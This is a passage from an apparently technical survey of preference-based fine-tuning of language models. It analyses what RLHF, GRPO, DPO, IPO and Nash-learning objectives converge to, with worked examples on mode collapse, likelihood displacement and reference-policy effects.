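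The reference ratios can be much more extreme for real text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, sampled two responses to each prompt from the language model Llama-2-7B. For most prompts, one response had nearly all of the pair's combined probability under the reference policy, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a response is a product with one factor per token (a word or piece of a word). If each additional token divides the probability by e on average, a response ten tokens longer is about 22,000 times less probable, and at β = 0.1 it needs an extra reward of 1 to compensate.

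Comparing individual strings may exaggerate the problem, though. A long answer can be improbable simply because there are many ways to word it. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the prompt asks for a drink suggestion, and the possible answers are coffee and tea. A user would care how often the model recommends coffee, not how often it uses a particular sentence to do so. If all the coffee answers have one reward and all the tea answers another, the ratio formula also holds for the total probabilities of the two groups, which may be far less lopsided than those of individual strings.

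### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained policy virtually ignores minority preferences because the reference policy already did. They consider it a bias of the algorithm, since it occurs even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference policy's influence. They think stopping training early might reduce the bias but could not eliminate it, because the target of training is itself biased.

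Their alternative target is the distribution s from the pooling formula, which they call the preference-matching policy. If the reward model implies that 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy produces the first 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. To find an objective with this maximizer, they replace the KL penalty with an unknown function R and maximize the average of r(y) + R(π(y)). At a maximum, r + R + π · R′ must be the same for every response. Under the desired policy r equals log π plus a constant, so the derivative of π · R must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

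R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect the result, because C₂/π averages to C₂ times the number of responses, which doesn't depend on the policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy is. The preference-matching objective is therefore equivalent to the usual KL-regularized objective with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

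The running example has a uniform reference policy, so its preference-matching policy is the β = 1 row of the table. That policy reproduces the reward model's preferences, including its wrong ranking of A and B. Preference matching also counts every wording as a separate response. Adding a second wording of A with the same score would raise A's total share from 0.34 to 0.50, even if no one's opinion changed.

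For many prompts, matching would be undesirable even with a perfect reward model. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues therefore aim for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

Their first experiments failed because the entropy term rewards a policy for spreading probability over all strings, and nearly all strings are gibberish. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each successive token is) of 2,344 when trained this way, compared with about 7 after standard training. They then used a conditional version that applies the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a cutoff, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. The cutoffs ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, far above the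 probability of any hundred-token response, so they presumably applied to individual tokens, although the accompanying theorem concerns whole responses.

They measured success by sampling pairs of responses and computing the KL divergence between the trained policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's. The conditional version reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. These are the paper's headline improvements of 29% and 41%. At β = 1, the only value the theory covers, the best reduction for OPT-1.3B was 24%.

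The standard runs at β = 1 ended at KL divergences of 0.01 and 0.00 from the reference policy, so training had barely changed the model. The conditional version of the new regularizer had lower entropy than standard training at every setting, even though the regularizer is supposed to encourage variety, and its responses were about twice as long. The experiments are good evidence that the method brings relative probabilities closer to the reward model's, but they don't show that it preserves a greater range of answers.

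### Mode collapse in the target itself

Mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time, may be built into the optimum of the training objective, though people often blame poor exploration or faulty optimization. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the choice between penalizing KL(π ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π) mainly determines the optimum's family of distributions. In common settings, such as a weak penalty or several correct answers with equal rewards, both penalties tend to produce a concentrated optimum.

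*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows only that the KL-regularized optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference policy can produce, and that probability can be negligible. In the example at β = 0.1, C has a probability of about two in a million, so a user would almost never see it.

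Equal rewards cause a different problem. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 100 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimum does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose an algorithm called MARA, which changes the target to spread probability more evenly across several good answers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only works against it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. If training treats this divisor as a constant when computing gradients, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. This target makes sense when a reward of zero has a definite meaning, as it does for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, but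 Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. With the scores above, the target would be 0.40 for A, 0.60 for B and 0 for C. Adding 1 to every score would raise C's share to 0.19 without changing any of the predicted preferences.

A network's limits can also turn a diverse target into a collapsed policy. When rewards are 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the optimum for a very small β is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the network can't represent that distribution exactly, training favors the available policy with the smallest KL divergence from it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that in this comparison, a difference in success rate counts 1/β times as much as a difference in KL divergence from the reference policy. At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 10 units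 of divergence, which is enough to justify always giving one answer that the reference policy gives once in 20,000 tries.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that dropping the KL penalty (β = 0) is common when a program can check the answers, whereas KL-regularized training has been of most interest for tasks without such checks. At exactly β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, so the objective no longer determines how varied the answers should be. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty of β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training on mathematics problems but substantially lowered accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar tradeoff in theory, and suggests that the penalty helps when the starting model is already capable and hinders learning when that model is weak.

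### How GRPO scores and penalizes responses

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, the current policy, π_old, generates a group of G responses, and each receives a reward. GRPO then converts the rewards to advantages by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

advantage of response i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

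If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero. Because of the division, doubling every reward has no effect. The updated policy, π, maximizes the average over the group of

(π(y_i) / π_old(y_i)) · advantage of i − β · D_i

where D_i = π_ref(y_i)/π(y_i) − log(π_ref(y_i)/π(y_i)) − 1

The full algorithm also clips the ratio π/π_old so that a single update can't move the policy too far. Vojnovic and Yun leave clipping out because they study stationary policies, which satisfy the conditions for a maximum when π_old = π. The ratio is then 1, so clipping has no effect.

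DeepSeek's researchers intended D_i as an estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref), and its average over responses from π does equal that divergence. Training, however, depends on how the penalty changes as π changes. The responses come from π_old, which stays fixed during the update, so the calculation ignores the fact that a response would appear more often if its probability went up. At π = π_old, the derivative of the average penalty with respect to π(y) is

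1 − π_ref(y) / π(y)

The derivative of KL(π_ref ‖ π) with respect to π(y) is −π_ref(y)/π(y). The gradient of GRPO's penalty has an extra 1, which makes no difference because the probabilities must sum to one. GRPO therefore computes the value of KL(π ‖ π_ref) but follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). Vojnovic and Yun call KL(π_ref ‖ π) the reverse KL divergence, whereas many papers on language models use "reverse" for KL(π ‖ π_ref).

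The order of the policies matters because KL(π_ref ‖ π) becomes very large when π assigns almost no probability to responses that π_ref often gives. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the KL divergence in both directions during reinforcement learning with the standard penalty, and found that increasing β reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref) much faster than KL(π_ref ‖ π). A policy can have a low KL(π ‖ π_ref) and still have lost many of the reference policy's ways of answering.

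### GRPO's stationary policies

Let adv(y) be the expected advantage of response y when the other G − 1 responses in its group come from π. Its average under π is zero, because the advantages in each group add up to zero. Vojnovic and Yun's condition for a stationary policy then becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − adv(y)/β)

Because adv(y) depends on π, this equation defines π only implicitly. It also requires the expected advantage of every response to stay below β. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the reference probability by e^x, while GRPO's stationary policy multiplies it by 1/(1 − x). The two factors are almost equal when x is near zero, but GRPO reduces the probability of bad responses much less. At x = −10, its factor is 0.09, compared with 0.00005 for the KL-regularized optimum.

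In groups of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order of the rewards matters. The expected advantage of a response is then its probability of beating a random response from π minus its probability of losing. In very large groups, the expected advantage is (r(y) − average reward) divided by the standard deviation of the reward under π. This division has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation, so the penalty weakens as the policy concentrates on one response and the standard deviation shrinks.

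For the 100 annotators at β = 0.1, the condition gives these policies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized optimum | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000002 |
| GRPO, very large groups, fitted scores | 0.004 | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| GRPO, groups of two, fitted scores | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| GRPO, groups of two, a random annotator judges each pair | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

With groups of two and the fitted scores, C is about 19,000 times as probable as it is at the KL-regularized optimum. In the last row, a randomly chosen annotator compares the two responses in each group without a reward model, and the most probable response changes from B to A. Vojnovic and Yun note that in this case GRPO's reward term has the same form as the payoff in a preference game, which the later section on Nash equilibria discusses.

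Questions with only two possible answers have explicit solutions. Let q be the reference policy's probability of the better answer, and γ the probability that it wins a comparison minus the probability that it loses. For groups of two, the stationary probability of the better answer is

½ · [1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4qβ/γ)]

and for very large groups it is

[1 + 2β²q + √(1 + 4β²q(1 − q))] / (2 + 2β²)

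The second formula contains neither the size of the reward difference nor γ. Any difference in expected reward, however small, has the same effect.

In the earlier case with a reward gap of 1, β = 0.5 and a reference ratio of 0.02, the KL-regularized optimum gives the preferred answer 13% of the time. GRPO gives it 52% of the time with groups of two and 81% with very large groups. If an annotator instead judges each pair afresh and chooses the preferred answer 73% of the time, GRPO with groups of two gives it 11% of the time, because γ falls from 1 to 0.46. So GRPO appears independent of the reference policy largely because it treats a modest difference in scores as a certain win.

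Whatever the reference policy, as long as q is above zero, the probability of the better answer is at least 1 − β/γ with groups of two and 1/(1 + β²) with very large groups. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used software library when Vojnovic and Yun wrote, these bounds are 96% (with γ = 1) and 99.8%. They hold even if q is one in a billion, but in practice a model would almost never generate an answer that unlikely during training, so it would have no opportunity to learn that the answer is better.

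### Changing the penalty or the normalization

Developers can make GRPO's penalty follow the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) by multiplying D_i by π(y_i)/π_old(y_i), which accounts for the change in how often each response appears. The stationary condition then returns to logarithmic pooling, with the expected advantage in place of the reward:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(adv(y)/β)

*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) derives an update of this form for GRPO with very large groups and describes it as consistent with Vojnovic and Yun, but the update matches their modified version rather than their main result. Which formula applies depends on how the software differentiates the penalty.

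If developers instead stop dividing by the standard deviation, the expected advantage becomes (1 − 1/G) times the difference between r(y) and the average reward, so the size of reward differences matters again. Making both changes recovers the KL-regularized optimum, but with an effective penalty of β/(1 − 1/G), which is twice the nominal β for groups of two.

The modified penalty can produce more than one stationary policy. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzed it for rewards of 0 and 1 and very large groups. If the current policy succeeds with probability p, a correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and an incorrect one −√(p/(1 − p)), so at p = 0.1 a success counts for 3 and a failure for −1/3. Suppose that each round of training finds the exact maximizer before generating new groups. The success rate in the next round is then

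σ( log(p_ref / (1 − p_ref)) + 1 / (β · √(p(1 − p) + ε)) )

where p_ref is the reference policy's success rate and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed point is a success rate that this formula maps to itself. Since the second term is always positive, every fixed point lies above p_ref, and Mroueh concludes that GRPO amplifies success. All correct answers get the same factor, so their relative probabilities remain those of the reference policy.

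Training may not reach a fixed point even when one exists. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 2, there are fixed points near 0.41, 0.99 and 1, and training from the reference policy converges to the lowest. With p_ref = 0.001 and β = 5, the success rate jumps from 0.1% to 35% in the first round and falls back to 0.15% in the second. The policy overshoots because rare successes have very large advantages, then falls back because those advantages shrink once successes are common. Mroueh proves convergence only for runs that start close enough to a fixed point where the formula's slope is between −1 and 1.

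Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on grade-school math problems at β = 0.1. One pass over the training data raised its success rate on 1,319 test questions from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates on individual questions moved toward their predicted fixed points but stopped well short of them, which Mroueh attributes to computational and statistical errors. At this β, the formula puts every fixed point above 99.99% for any question that the reference model answers correctly at least once in a thousand attempts, and Vojnovic and Yun's bound for the original penalty is 99%. The experiment confirms the direction of the change, but the small model and short training run affected the final success rate far more than the location of the fixed points did.

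## What DPO and IPO converge to

If the policy can represent any distribution over responses and the comparisons determine a finite score for every response, DPO's minimizer is the policy that RLHF is meant to find, the KL-regularized optimum for the fitted Bradley-Terry reward. Real training runs can violate both conditions. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, converges to a different policy.

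### From the optimum to a loss

Rearranging the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the DPO loss for one comparison:

−log σ( β · log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β · log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) )

The quantity β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function can be put in this form without changing the preferences it predicts. Subtracting β · log Z from a reward gives the implicit reward of the policy that is optimal for that reward. If the policy can be any distribution, searching over policies is therefore the same problem as searching over reward functions.

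With equally many comparisons of each pair from the 100 annotators and β = 0.1, DPO converges to the same policy as training a reward model and then doing perfect reinforcement learning on it. This equivalence doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true.

The equivalence requires enough coverage. Suppose developers collect comparisons of A with B only. At β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when A is 7.4 times as probable as B, and it doesn't depend on the probability of C. A policy that keeps this ratio has the same loss whether it answers C 99% of the time or never. This happens because DPO's loss compares the policy with π_ref only on responses in the dataset. In RLHF, the KL penalty covers everything the policy generates, so moving probability to C increases the penalty, and only a high reward for C can offset the increase.

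### When the policy class is limited

A neural network with shared parameters can't represent every distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) isolates this limitation by assuming unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It proves that DPO chooses, among the implicit rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. A reward model also converges to the closest fit it can express, but in DPO the policy's limits also restrict the rewards.

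The example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so the policy can't rank both of the first two responses above the third, even though the true rewards do.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair. The true gap is 1, so βθ approaches 1, which pushes the best response to the bottom. With β = 1, the policies are:

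| | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |
| AuxDPO (described below) | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

DPO leaves the model worse than it was before training, even with perfect data and a loss at its exact minimum. A moderate imbalance is enough to cause this. If the other two pairs are equally common, the ranking of the first two responses reverses once about 65% of the comparisons are between the first and third. The failure occurs even with full coverage, since the reference policy produces all three responses equally often.

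RLHF with an accurate reward model can't have this problem, even with the same one-parameter policy. The KL penalty is zero for the reference policy, so any policy that scores better than it on the RLHF objective must have at least as high an average reward. This advantage depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy's implicit reward.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires δ(y) · ∇log π(y), with the gradient taken at the reference policy, to average zero over responses from π_ref. For large β, the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through the average of r(y) · ∇log π(y), so adding such a δ to the reward doesn't change the solution.

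In the example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the first two responses must have the same δ. Setting βθ = −0.5, with δ = 1.5 for those two responses and δ = 0 for the third, fits all the reward gaps exactly, however many comparisons each pair has. At β = 1, this solution moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as RLHF. The two solutions converge as β grows, but the default of β = 0.1 in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments is far from that limit.

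Gopalan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also beat DPO on two smaller models, although IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one of those tests. These gains may not all come from correcting the projection, because the extra variables can also absorb mislabeled comparisons, which would help even if the network could represent the optimum.

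### Unanimous comparisons

In DPO, the policy itself determines the scores, so when unanimous comparisons drive a score gap to infinity, the loser's probability relative to the winner's approaches zero, however large β is. If B wins all ten of its comparisons with C, C's probability relative to B's approaches zero at β = 100 just as it does at β = 0.1.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, but a larger β can still limit it after the reward model is trained. If a developer stops training the reward model when the reward gap between B and C is log 19, and the reference policy is uniform, the optimal odds of B over C are 19 to 1 at β = 1 but only 1.3 to 1 at β = 10. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the reward model removes an important source of regularization, so DPO may converge to a policy that always gives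 the same response.

DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so the gap stays finite in an actual run. Its final size depends on the learning rate and the length of training, which don't appear in the formula for the optimum.

### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, so it can improve while both probabilities fall. If the winner's probability drops from 0.1 to 0.01 and the loser's from 0.1 to 0.0001, the ratio rises from 1 to 100, but almost 99% of the probability is now on other responses.

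*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss improves. By this definition, displacement can occur even at DPO's exact target. For the 100 annotators at β = 0.1, the average falls from −1.10 under the reference policy to −3.85 at the minimizer, because nearly all the probability goes to B, which wins only 47% of the comparisons. A fall in this average therefore doesn't show that training has missed its target. How much the fall matters depends on which responses gain the probability, and Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses.

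They demonstrated this by training models on one prompt at a time, where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement and the answers were single tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting.

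Shared parameters are essential to this effect. If each response had its own adjustable number, as in the simple policy described in the first section, a DPO update on one pair would raise the winner's number, lower the loser's and leave the rest alone. The winner's probability would have to rise. A language model instead computes each token's number, or logit, as the inner product of the token's vector with a vector that represents the text so far. Updating that second vector changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

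⟨vector of z, vector of winner − vector of loser⟩

As a simplified example, let the vectors be (1, 0) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents negation. The winner, "No", minus the loser, "Never", is (0, 1). The update therefore leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by one unit and raises that of "Yes" by one unit. Nothing in the update favors a negative answer, because "No" and "Never" have the same first coordinate and it cancels.

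For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, called CHES, from the model's internal vectors for the two responses. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback comparisons, with scores that differed between groups. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability when scores were lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

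Most worryingly, DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often even when refusals are marked as preferred. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of answers to unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained two models on them with DPO. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, which caused the same problem as the pair "No" and "Never". Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented it, but refusal rates rose less than with filtering.

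Other explanations concern the dynamics of training. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the preferred response's, when each is divided by its reference value. But this asymmetry depends on the choice of variables. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) gives a formula in which an update pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal weight. The paper also reports that both can fall when DPO trains Pythia-410M, a small model, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes a finding by Ren and Sutherland that pushing down rejected responses concentrates probability on the token that was already most likely at each position.

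Displacement is particularly harmful when few answers are acceptable, as in mathematics and reasoning, because probability lost by a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened performance on such tasks. Developers commonly respond by adding the supervised term that Razin and colleagues tested, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found little decline in the probability of preferred responses when such a term was included. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty instead. With either change, the training target is no longer the KL-regularized optimum.

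### A poor reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than the response it beat. For a preferred response i and a dispreferred response j, their condition is

log(π_ref(i) / π_ref(j)) > −(r(i) − r(j)) / β

This is the condition under which i overtakes j at the KL-regularized optimum. A sufficiently poor reference policy violates it, but that doesn't separate the two methods. Let m be the difference between the implicit rewards of i and j, and suppose annotators choose i with probability p = σ(r(i) − r(j)). The average DPO loss for the pair is

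−p · log σ(m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−m)

Its derivative is σ(m) − p, so the minimum is at m = r(i) − r(j), which is also the value of m at the RLHF optimum. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the resulting policy favors i or j. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO holds in either case.

Their proof that the condition is necessary starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the probability of i relative to j and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it includes only comparisons that i wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model, j also wins some, and the loss on those rises by more than the loss on i's wins falls. If i always won, the argument would work equally well for a reference policy that satisfies the condition, since no step uses the assumption that the condition is violated. The argument therefore proves only that DPO has no finite minimizer when the labels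 for every pair are unanimous.

The earlier example with a reward gap of 1, β = 0.5 and a reference ratio of 0.02 violates the condition. If annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time, DPO and RLHF both converge to a policy that gives that answer 13% of the time. If annotators always choose it, DPO moves toward giving it 100% of the time, and so does RLHF if its reward model also reaches an infinite reward gap between the two answers.

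Yang and colleagues are right that the shared target can leave a preferred response less likely than the alternative. DPO's loss does control how often training moves the ratio toward the preferred response, which Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy. They prove that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For the 100 annotators, this guarantees only that DPO's accuracy is within 37 percentage points of the best possible, whereas the true gap is about 3 points. Even perfect accuracy would not ensure that the model usually gives the preferred response.

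Yang and colleagues estimate that their condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a standard dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. The reference policy's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 46.7, and rewards shift them by only 0.20 on average. That shift corresponds to an average reward gap of 0.02. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a nearly even split at that gap, so the rewards are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The large spread may partly reflect differences in length and wording between individual strings.

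Differences this large can slow training. If the reference log-ratio is −47 and β = 0.1, the weight on the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. With a reference log-ratio of about −3.9 (a ratio of 0.02), it falls only to 0.40. Yang and colleagues say policies get trapped before the responses become equally likely, but the gradient still points toward the preferred response.

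Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), requires a larger implicit reward gap in favor of each labeled winner. To test it, they made poor reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then measured how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's, adjusting for length. DPO won 15% to 17% of the time and CPO 24% to 28%. The experiment is good evidence that a poor reference policy hurts DPO and that requiring a larger gap helps. It doesn't show that DPO and RLHF differ, because it includes no RLHF run from the same reference policies.

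### IPO's target

IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a win rate. It maximizes the probability that a response from π beats an opponent drawn from a fixed distribution μ, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The average probability that response y beats such an opponent is

(Pμ)(y) = the sum over j of μ(j) · P(y over j)

This is an ordinary KL-regularized objective with Pμ as the reward, so its optimum is

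π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^((Pμ)(y)/β)

Developers don't know Pμ, but they can reach this optimum with a squared loss on individual comparisons. Let h be the log of π(winner)/π(loser) minus the same quantity for π_ref. For each comparison, IPO minimizes

(h − 1/(2β))²

To see why this works, write s(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h is a difference of two such values. If both responses in each pair come independently from μ, setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to s(i) to zero gives

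s(i) − average of s under μ = ((Pμ)(i) − ½) / β

The values of s therefore equal Pμ/β plus a constant, which is the optimum above. No step assumes that the preferences follow any scores.

A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so IPO can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If a dataset contains only B and C, equally often, and B always wins, the factor is e^(1/(2β)), about 148, where DPO's would be infinite. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a family of objectives that average some function Ψ of the preference probability q. IPO uses q itself. The function Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which is infinite at q = 1, gives DPO's optimum if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

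IPO's finite target doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. Like DPO's, its loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

For the 100 annotators, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the two methods converge to these policies:

| Distribution μ of responses in the comparisons | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
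| Uniform | DPO | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.000002 |
| Uniform | IPO | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 5% C, the rest split equally | DPO | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.000007 |
| 5% C, the rest split equally | IPO | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |

IPO's policies are less concentrated, but IPO also ranks the responses by their win rate against μ, as the fitted Bradley-Terry scores do. A therefore again outranks B only if μ(C) is below one ninth, so dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't ensure that the Condorcet winner comes first.

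Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this limitation is general. With a uniform reference policy, no fixed μ makes IPO rank the Condorcet winner first for every preference matrix that has one. Some μ works for each such matrix, but choosing it requires information about the preferences developers are trying to learn. For some matrices with a consistent majority order, no μ that includes every response makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

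Under a stronger condition, IPO preserves the order of the responses for every μ. The condition is that, for any three responses, the preference for the highest-ranked over the lowest-ranked is at least as strong as either preference involving the middle one. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition. The 100 annotators violate it, because only 55% of them prefer A to C, while 95% prefer B to C.

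Experiments don't consistently favor IPO's target over DPO's. In a test by Gopalan and colleagues, IPO reached 31.7% accuracy on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, while DPO reached 27.1%. But in Yang and colleagues' main comparison of chat responses, IPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 20.4% and DPO 25.1%. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple tests.

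## The Nash equilibrium of a preference game

IPO ranks responses by their win rate against a fixed distribution μ, so its target depends on μ. A preference game removes this dependence by replacing μ with a second policy that also maximizes its own win rate. The target is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time.

### The game and its value

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training language models this way. Two players pick policies π and π′, each policy generates a response, and a random annotator chooses between the two. The first player's payoff is the probability that the annotator chooses its response:

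P(π over π′) = the sum over i and j of π(i) · π′(j) · P(i over j)

where P(i over i) is ½. The second player's payoff is one minus this. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

If the number of possible responses is finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees an equilibrium. According to the theorem, the highest payoff v that the first player can guarantee itself is also the lowest to which the second player can limit it. The payoffs sum to 1, so the second player can guarantee itself 1 − v. Both players have the same options and rules, so 1 − v = v, which gives v = ½. Some policy π* therefore wins at least half the time against every rival. If both players choose π*, each gets ½ and neither can do better by switching.

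In the running example, π* always answers A, which wins 55% of the time against either of the other responses. The fitted Bradley-Terry reward instead favors B. If both players always answer B, either one could switch to A and win 55% of the time instead of 50%, a gain of 0.05. The duality gap of always answering B is the sum of the two players' gains, 0.10.

An equilibrium policy need not have the highest win rate against a weaker opponent. Against the uniform reference policy, always answering A wins 53% of the time and always answering B wins 63%. Developers often evaluate models by their win rate against a fixed baseline, and here that test would rank B above A.

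The existence proof also assumes that players can mix policies freely, which a network with shared parameters may not allow. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) starts from a limited set of policies and lets each player draw one at random. An equilibrium then exists, but its guarantee holds only on average over prompts and against rivals from the same set, so the equilibrium mixture could still lose consistently on some kinds of prompt.

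### An equilibrium for a cycle

Suppose that, of another 100 annotators, 35 rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst; 25 rank them B, C, A; 20 rank them C, A, B; and 20 rank them C, B, A. Then 55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. Every response loses to another, so the equilibrium policy has to randomize among responses.

If the equilibrium uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time against the mixture. Otherwise a rival could win more than half the time by always giving the most successful one. For A, the advantage over B must offset the disadvantage against C:

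0.05 · π(B) = 0.15 · π(C)

so B is three times as probable as C. The same condition for B is 0.05 · π(A) = 0.10 · π(C), so A is twice as probable as C.

| | First choice of | Borda score | Equilibrium probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 0.450 | 1/3 |
| B | 25% | 0.525 | 1/2 |
| C | 40% | 0.525 | 1/6 |

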